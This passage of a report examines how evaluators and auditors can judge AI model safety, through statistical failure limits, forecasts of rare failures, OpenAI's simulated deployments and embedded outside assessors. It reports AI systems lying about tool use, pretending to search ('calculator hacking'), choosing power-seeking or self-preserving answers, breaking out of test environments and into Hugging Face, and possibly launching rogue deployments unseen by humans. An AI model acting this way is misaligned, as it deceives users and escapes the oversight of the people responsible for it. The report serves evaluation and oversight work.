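Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, attaches to the calculation. Three are hard to meet for AI models: that the tests resemble real use, that the tests are independent, and that the testers notice every failure.

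A reactor's protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so one test has no effect on the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, also assume that tests are independent when they model the safety of self-driving vehicles, where a trip could count as one test. But M's evaluator may have produced the 3,000 tasks from 50 templates by changing names and dates. If M handles every version of a template the same way, the evaluator has only 50 independent tests, and the limit is 5.8%. For clean records, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

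It is easy to see whether a reactor has shut down, but people can disagree about whether M had permission to delete a file. If the evaluator's checks miss one unauthorised action in five, the clean record supports a limit of only about 1 in 800.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a low failure rate can produce many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At 0.1%, a million tasks would produce 1,000 unauthorised changes to records. M's true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a million tasks would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that, for software on which many lives depend, testing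 would take far too long to establish extremely low failure rates.

### Usage profiles

The limit of 0.1% applies to customers whose tasks resemble the tests. A usage profile is the share of each kind of task in a test set or a deployment. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile, a term the software engineer John Musa explained in a much-cited 1993 article.

M had no chance to fail in the 2,970 tasks that did not let it change records, so all the evidence about how M uses its permission comes from the other 30. For 30 clean tasks, the formula gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate in tasks that allow changes. The limit for a particular customer is 9.5% multiplied by the share of that customer's tasks that allow changes.

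| Share of tasks that allow changes | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the tests | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| 20% | 1.9% | 19,000 |
| 100% | 9.5% | 95,000 |

If the tests include some failures, the evaluator can estimate a customer's rate by reweighting them. Write *p*(*x*) for the share of the tests that are of kind *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the share of the customer's tasks that are of that kind. Each test gets the weight *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The evaluator counts a failure as 1 and a success as 0, multiplies each result by its weight, and takes the average:

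estimated rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × (1 for a failure, 0 for a success)

If M had failed in one of the 30 tasks that allowed changes, the plain average would be 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. For a customer whose tasks allow changes 20% of the time, that failure would have a weight of 0.20/0.01, or 20, so the estimate would be 20 in 3,000, or 0.67%. Multiplying the failure rate in the tasks that allow changes, 1 in 30, by 20% gives the same result.

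An estimate from a single failure is very rough. With no failures, the weighted average is zero for every customer, which is uninformative, so the evaluator has to reweight the limit instead. Bishop and Povyakalo show that a cautious way to do this is to multiply the limit by the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) for any kind of task. They also describe this as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. For a customer whose tasks all allow changes, the largest ratio is 100, so the evaluator's 3,000 tests count as only 30.

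The limit is most sensitive to kinds of task that were rare in the tests. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of task, but only six tests are of the rarest kind. If real use has the same mix, the limit is 0.1%. If the rarest kind rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the limit rises to 4%. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the limit to 0.22%. An evaluator who doesn't know the customer can therefore get a lot of protection from a few hundred extra tests of rare kinds of task.

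### Kinds of task that nobody tested

Reweighting fails when a customer's work includes a kind of task that was absent from the tests. The share *p*(*x*) is then zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no results to reweight. Suppose 5% of a customer's tasks involve merging duplicate records, which the evaluator never tested. As far as the tests show, M might get every merge wrong, so the limit cannot be below 5%. A limit below 5% may still be reasonable if M handled other changes well, but it would rest on a judgement that merging resembles the tested tasks, not on a test result.

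*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement for reweighting a model's answers instead of its tasks: every answer the model could give must have some chance of appearing in the sample.

Reweighting also assumes that tasks of the same kind have the same failure rate in the tests and in use. For example, "tasks that allow changes" could mean correcting phone numbers in the tests and cancelling orders at the customer's company. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a harmful request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator could divide the tasks into narrower kinds, but each would then have fewer tests and a higher limit.

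### Worst cases for an unknown deployment

An evaluator who doesn't know the customer's usage profile can calculate the limit for every profile that seems possible and report the highest. For M, the highest is 9.5%, for a customer whose tasks all allow changes. That profile is plausible because a customer might build a product that uses M only to update addresses.

The evaluator could get a much lower worst-case limit from the same number of tests. If all 3,000 tasks had allowed changes and M had failed none, the limit would have been 0.1% for every mix of tasks, because no customer's share of such tasks can exceed 100%. The opinion would then not need its fifth condition. Tasks that allow changes take more work to set up, since the evaluator needs realistic records and rules about who may change them, but the 2,970 tasks in which M could not fail added almost no evidence.

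This works because the evaluator knows which kind of task is dangerous. Without that knowledge, the evaluator has to test every kind enough to cover its largest possible share of use. If there are ten kinds of task and a customer might do only one of them, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires about 3,000 clean tests of each kind for a limit of 0.1%, or 30,000 altogether. If the evaluator can assume that no kind makes up more than 30% of anyone's use, 900 tests of each kind are enough, or 9,000 altogether.

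A worst-case assessment is only as good as its list of the kinds of conditions the system could face. An evaluator drawing up the AI equivalent of a reactor's site envelope can list permissions and tools fairly completely, but not subjects, languages or ways of phrasing a request.

### How doubts about the conditions add up

If five independent conditions on M each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. Multiplying this by the evaluator's 95% gives 56%. A customer who knows nothing more can therefore be sure only that the claim is at least 56% likely to be true, although the evaluator reported 95%.

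The multiplication uses the evaluator's 95% as the probability that the claim is true under the conditions, but the test result shows only that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance if M's failure rate were above the limit. To calculate the probability that the claim is true, the evaluator must also estimate how likely various failure rates were before the tests. The product is still a useful guide to how much the conditions reduce confidence.

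The 0.56 is a minimum, since the claim may still be true when a condition fails. For example, a customer may have fine-tuned M on its own letter templates without making M any more likely to delete files. If the claim were certain to be true whenever a condition failed, the total would be 0.56 + 0.41 = 0.97. The right figure lies between 0.56 and 0.97, but the evaluator can't say where, having tested M only under the conditions.

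Independence matters because conditions may fail together or separately. If the companies that break one condition also break all the others, all five conditions hold at 90% of companies, and the guaranteed confidence is about 0.86. If each company breaks at most one condition, all five hold at only 50% of companies, and the guaranteed confidence falls to about 0.48. Both patterns are plausible. A careless company might ignore every condition. But a company that runs M on its own computers can keep the weights the same and may be tempted to switch off the filters. One that uses M through the developer's service keeps the filters but may get new weights without knowing.

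An assessor who doesn't know how the conditions are related can calculate the minimum probability that they all hold by adding up their probabilities of failure and subtracting the total from 1. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) does this for an imaginary care robot whose three layers of protection work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The guaranteed minimum is 0.770, while multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the layers fail independently, gives 0.787. According to the paper, some failures are likely to occur together because the layers share a language model. The two results are close for three fairly reliable layers but further apart for the five conditions on M, where multiplying gives 0.59 and the minimum is 0.50.

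More testing would hardly help M's customer. With 4,600 clean tasks instead of 3,000, the evaluator could claim 99% confidence, but the customer's guaranteed minimum would rise only from 0.56 to 0.58. If the customer instead confirmed just two of the five conditions, the minimum would rise to 0.69.

A customer that fails one of these conditions may also still be able to use the evaluator's tests. For example, a customer with changes allowed in 5% of tasks fails the fifth condition but can still calculate a limit of 0.48%. The evaluator must publish how many tests of each kind M passed, because such a customer cannot calculate any limit from the total of 3,000 alone.

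### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if the tests match the customer's work, there are usually far fewer tests than real tasks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that do not appear in a small test set but would appear in a large deployment.

A model's answers are partly random, so a model that nearly always refuses a request may comply if someone repeats it often enough. Angell and colleagues measured this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most predictable answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

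Jones and colleagues base their forecast on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail result because it shows how close a query came to causing a failure.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in the test set, for example 1,000 queries.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a curve to how quickly the probability rises among the riskiest queries.
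3. Extend the curve to estimate the riskiest query in a larger set, for example 100,000 queries.

The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records. If each probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent moves closer to zero by the same proportion every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%, or 10⁻². The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero. Repeating that step gives a forecast of 10⁻¹·³³, or about 5%, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or about 13%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

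The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested two Claude models and their versions before safety training, making forecasts from small samples of these queries and comparing the forecasts with the results for much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the riskiest query, 72% were.

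A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as correct if the true figure is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But the errors were mostly on the cautious side. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote system prompts for many kinds of assistant and forecast how likely the riskiest prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model that picks a bad answer may not act on it when it has tools.

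The method has limits that matter for an early opinion. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so they did not test how well the forecasts hold when usage changes. They forecast at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular model may get billions a day. The curve depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a very different forecast. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this took little compute, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

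Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give any harmful answer to a given query. They alter the model's internal signals to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same kind of ratio as *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), applied to answers. In tests on fairly small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

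### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to solve the usage-profile problem by drawing its tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers serves as a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. The researchers simulated only one answer per conversation because simulating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

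The research team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones in April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

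The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers, with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, for comparison.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
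| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of the change. OpenAI's blog post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

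An error of 1.5 times is good for a forecast, and half of the forecasts had larger errors, but even an error of that size matters near a limit. If a simulation estimated M's rate at 0.07% and the true rate were 1.5 times that, the true rate would be 0.105%, which is over the limit in the opinion.

OpenAI also reports that the simulations correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases. The detailed results from Williams and colleagues show that this was 12 of 13 cases, which were types of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, across three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted 7 of the 13 correctly. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulations got 20 right and the usual tests 16.

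The simulations were not clearly more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer who relied on the simulations would sometimes replace a good forecast with a worse one.

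Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real product, such as the way tools responded. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering could make the forecasts much more reliable. The replayed conversations also looked realistic to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. This makes evaluation awareness less of a concern than it was with invented tasks.

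#### Public data for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators cannot see a developer's private conversation data. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the work with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

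*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The replayed chats reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, even though the original chats were with much older models. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the reasoning is often the only sign that the model had doubts.

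These results are encouraging for independent evaluators, but OpenAI produced them with its own models and used its own private data as the benchmark. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies'.

#### Agents

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent might edit a file or query a database that has since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

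The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. Another model compared a real and a simulated version of each session's last step and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all that information. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This shows that the simulation was realistic for that model, but it is a weaker result than a correct forecast for a new model, which may call tools in ways that do not appear in the old sessions.

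#### Very rare failures

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers could replay more of the riskier conversations and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but they would have to know which conversations are risky.

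Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for unfamiliar problems. They assumed the search would notice a problem only after it had occurred ten times, and allowed for up to ten different new problems. These assumptions gave a detection threshold of about 0.003%. For a known problem with no cases in 700,000 conversations, the zero-failure limit would be about 0.0004%, roughly seven times lower.

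### Why replaying past use helps less with a new kind of deployment

A replay relies on the usage profile of an earlier product. This works well when people use the new model much as they used the old one, because the weights *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) are then all close to 1. A new kind of deployment can include tasks that never occurred in the old product, and replaying more old conversations does not add those tasks to the test.

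The chats in WildChat are mostly short and do not involve tools, so they give a model few opportunities to misuse them. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six kinds of misbehaviour they thought were most connected with agents, such as claiming to work in the background. Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other kinds.

Private data has gaps too. For the main forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from ChatGPT's business version, requests from software that other companies had built on the models, and anything with an attached file. Many businesses use AI in these ways. The researchers also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. Users also change their behaviour, for example by asking a model to update records once it can.

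If M's developer replayed a million old conversations from a chatbot that had no access to records, the evaluator would learn a lot about M's politeness and accuracy in conversation. The replays would show no unauthorised changes, but only because M could not change records in them. The evidence on unauthorised changes would still consist of the original 30 tasks.

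## How can outsiders verify the judgement and the statements behind it?

Much of the evidence for an early opinion comes from the developer. The opinion on M, for example, depends on the developer's unchecked statement about which safety filters customers will get. Outsiders therefore have to check the developer's statements as well as the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, apply their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes the purpose as confirming claims about critical capabilities and safeguards or adding evidence for them. An assessor who only confirms the developer's results can show that the company reported its tests correctly, but needs an independent method to show that it chose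 the wrong tests.

### From reading documents to continuous access

These methods run roughly from the one that depends most on the developer's honesty to the one that depends on it least.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Contradictions between policies, test reports and public claims | Anything the developer left out or described wrongly |
| Interviewing staff | Rules that exist only on paper, and worries that never reached a report | Whatever the interviewees don't know or don't dare to mention |
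| Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests | Mistakes and favourable selection in the reported results | Dangers that the developer's tests don't measure |
| Running private tests | Abilities and failures that the developer didn't look for | Behaviour that takes more skill or time to bring out |
| Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one | A different model or weaker filters in the product on sale | Differences that affect few requests or few customers |
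| Continuous access | Changes after the audit, and models that the developer didn't mention | Tampering with the monitoring itself |

To check M's filters, an auditor could start with the developer's written release procedure, which shows what the company intends. An engineer might then mention in an interview that the team switches one filter off when the service is overloaded. Interviews are most useful when the auditor picks the interviewees, because a company that picks them can leave out its internal critics.

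Rerunning a sample of a developer's tests can miss errors. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, of which 2 are wrong. An auditor who reruns 8 tests chosen at random has only a 36% chance of including a wrong one, and would have to rerun 27 for a 90% chance. Rerunning also repeats any flaw in the tests' design. For example, a second evaluator who repeated the tests on M would again have only 30 tasks in which M could change a record.

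Some evaluators keep part of their test material private so that developers cannot train models on it. SecureBio, for example, holds back a separate set of biology tasks. But the tasks still pass through the developer's computers when the evaluator runs them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the developer cannot see the tests and the auditor cannot copy the model. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of such a system from the organisation OpenMined, but so far only on small models that are not used in products.

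Evaluators also have to check their own test environments. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such incidents could harm outsiders. They can also make the results unreliable, since a model with unexpected internet access might look up an answthat the evaluator thinks it worked out itself. The evaluator should have someone try to break out of the environment before the tests begin, and report the result along with the scores.

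Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical "signatures" to confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. An auditor could send the same prompts many times to both versions and compare how often each answer appears. If the audited model answers a certain prompt with "yes" 70% of the time and the public one does so in only 80 of 200 attempts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method is much weaker when the developer sends only some requests to a different model. If 5% of requests went to the second model in this example, the share of "yes" answers would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, and the auditor would need several thousand attempts to notice. To check the filters, the auditor could open an ordinary customer account under another name and send requests that the filters had blocked during the evaluation.

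With continuous access, auditors can repeat these checks over time. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. They suggest reviewing a company's governance about once or twice a year, reviewing the decisions involved in each release or serious incident after it happens, and checking filters and other settings automatically. An automated daily test could reveal a change to M's filters within a day. But the auditor would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, and a developer that controls the logs could leave entries out.

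A company can also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. AI evaluators may hesitate to do this while they depend on the company for access to its next model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these methods into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their expectations as of January 2026.

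| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Typical access | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its reasoning text; written statements from the company | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews in several departments | Full access to all models; training data; live monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Logs that expose tampering; inspection of hardware; visits at short notice |
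| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning |
| Blind spots | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered chips | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |
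| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Available now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the examined model is the deployed one, which would cover the statement about M's filters. Audits at either level can find honest mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They designed AAL-4 for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

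Even AAL-4, the highest assurance level, covers only the developer. An AAL-4 auditor could establish that M's developer never trained a secret version and ships its filters as described, without learning anything about a hospital that has connected M to its prescription system.

The scale is also an untested proposal. Nobody has measured how often AAL-1 audits miss problems that AAL-2 audits find, so readers can learn from an audit's level what the auditors did, but not how often auditors at that level are right.

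### AEF-1: a minimum standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models.

Several clauses of the standard concern the evaluator's ties to the company. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its questions cover equity stakes and whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

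The word "simultaneously" excludes past and prospective ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a post on his personal blog, points out that an evaluator could have left the company last month, or be considering a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. He cites an assessment of Anthropic for which METR disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Academic journals usually count past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, includes those from the 48 months before a paper's submission.

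Bak-Coleman's other objections concern competitors and relatives. Section 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's equity stake. The checklist might not cover shares that an evaluator has given to a sister. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models.

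A longer period and a wider definition of competing interests could close the first two gaps, but a strict ban would exclude many people who understand frontier models well, because they have worked for one of the few companies that build them. A compromise used by American heart specialists might suit AI. When they write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a company, or to a maker of competing products, may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Similarly, an AI evaluator with such ties could explain how a model works but not help write the conclusion.

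SecureBio's policy shows how an evaluator can protect unfavourable findings. It follows AEF-1 and does not let developers redact results to hide them. SecureBio removes dangerous biological information and protected intellectual property, and says whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Without that statement, a reader couldn't tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or the main objection.

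### METR's pilot at four companies

METR assessed more than single models in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 and examines whether AI agents that the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

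Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning text, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote a single public report. METR sorted the evidence into the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

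The exercise was tied to a fixed window instead of a release date, which suits a risk that comes from internal use. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some had that right under earlier arrangements with METR. They saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

The companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, which limits what a reader can infer from the list of participants. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the public report could look the same. METR could have helped readers by publishing the number of companies that started, while still allowing them to withdraw.

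Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and reports that no important redactions went unmentioned. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The evaluators sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and they avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

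METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions make its report more credible than one that left them out. But they show that readers should not treat it as a good sign when METR says nothing about a company in the report. For example, a board that wanted to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring would have to find out some other way.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to:

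- choose evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings
- use several organisations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish their findings and speak directly to the board, with redactions only for specific reasons such as security
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
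- give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi reproduces the details of each assignment.

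| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A team of six spends four months assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the employees with whom the team may have substantive conversations |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning to date, including any that its monitors missed | The first phase covers only that training run, and the two sides have yet to settle the scope of a second assessment |
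| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms allow it to publish something an assessor hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are stronger than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because readers can at least learn that OpenAI withheld something.

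Critics mostly objected to the assessors' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the scope of METR's work "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI's apparent reason for firing them was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the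 firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

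Both sides may be right. A training log can be far more revealing than an interview, and OpenAI has good reason to restrict it. But selected records help only with questions somebody has already thought to ask, while an employee who can speak freely may point out a problem that no record was meant to capture. Altman promised the access an employee would have, and access to a pre-approved list of colleagues falls well short of that.

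Outside investigators need enough time as well as access. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

If OpenAI had made M, its programme would also leave the statement about M's filters unchecked. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A customer would therefore learn something about the model's hidden tendencies but little about whether the product on sale matches the one evaluated.

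### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first partner for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models, assess their alignment and examine their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

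This planned access is broader than what OpenAI announced. Embedded evaluators could follow decisions about a model as staff make them and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic concedes that many details are unsettled and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its announcement describes a plan, so it can't yet show whether an Accenture employee will be able to read messages that are unfavourable to Anthropic.

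The main objection is that Accenture has financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic justifies this by the urgency of the work and says that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. This seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. But a firm that sees how its clients use AI may spot assumptions about deployment that a specialist laboratory would miss.

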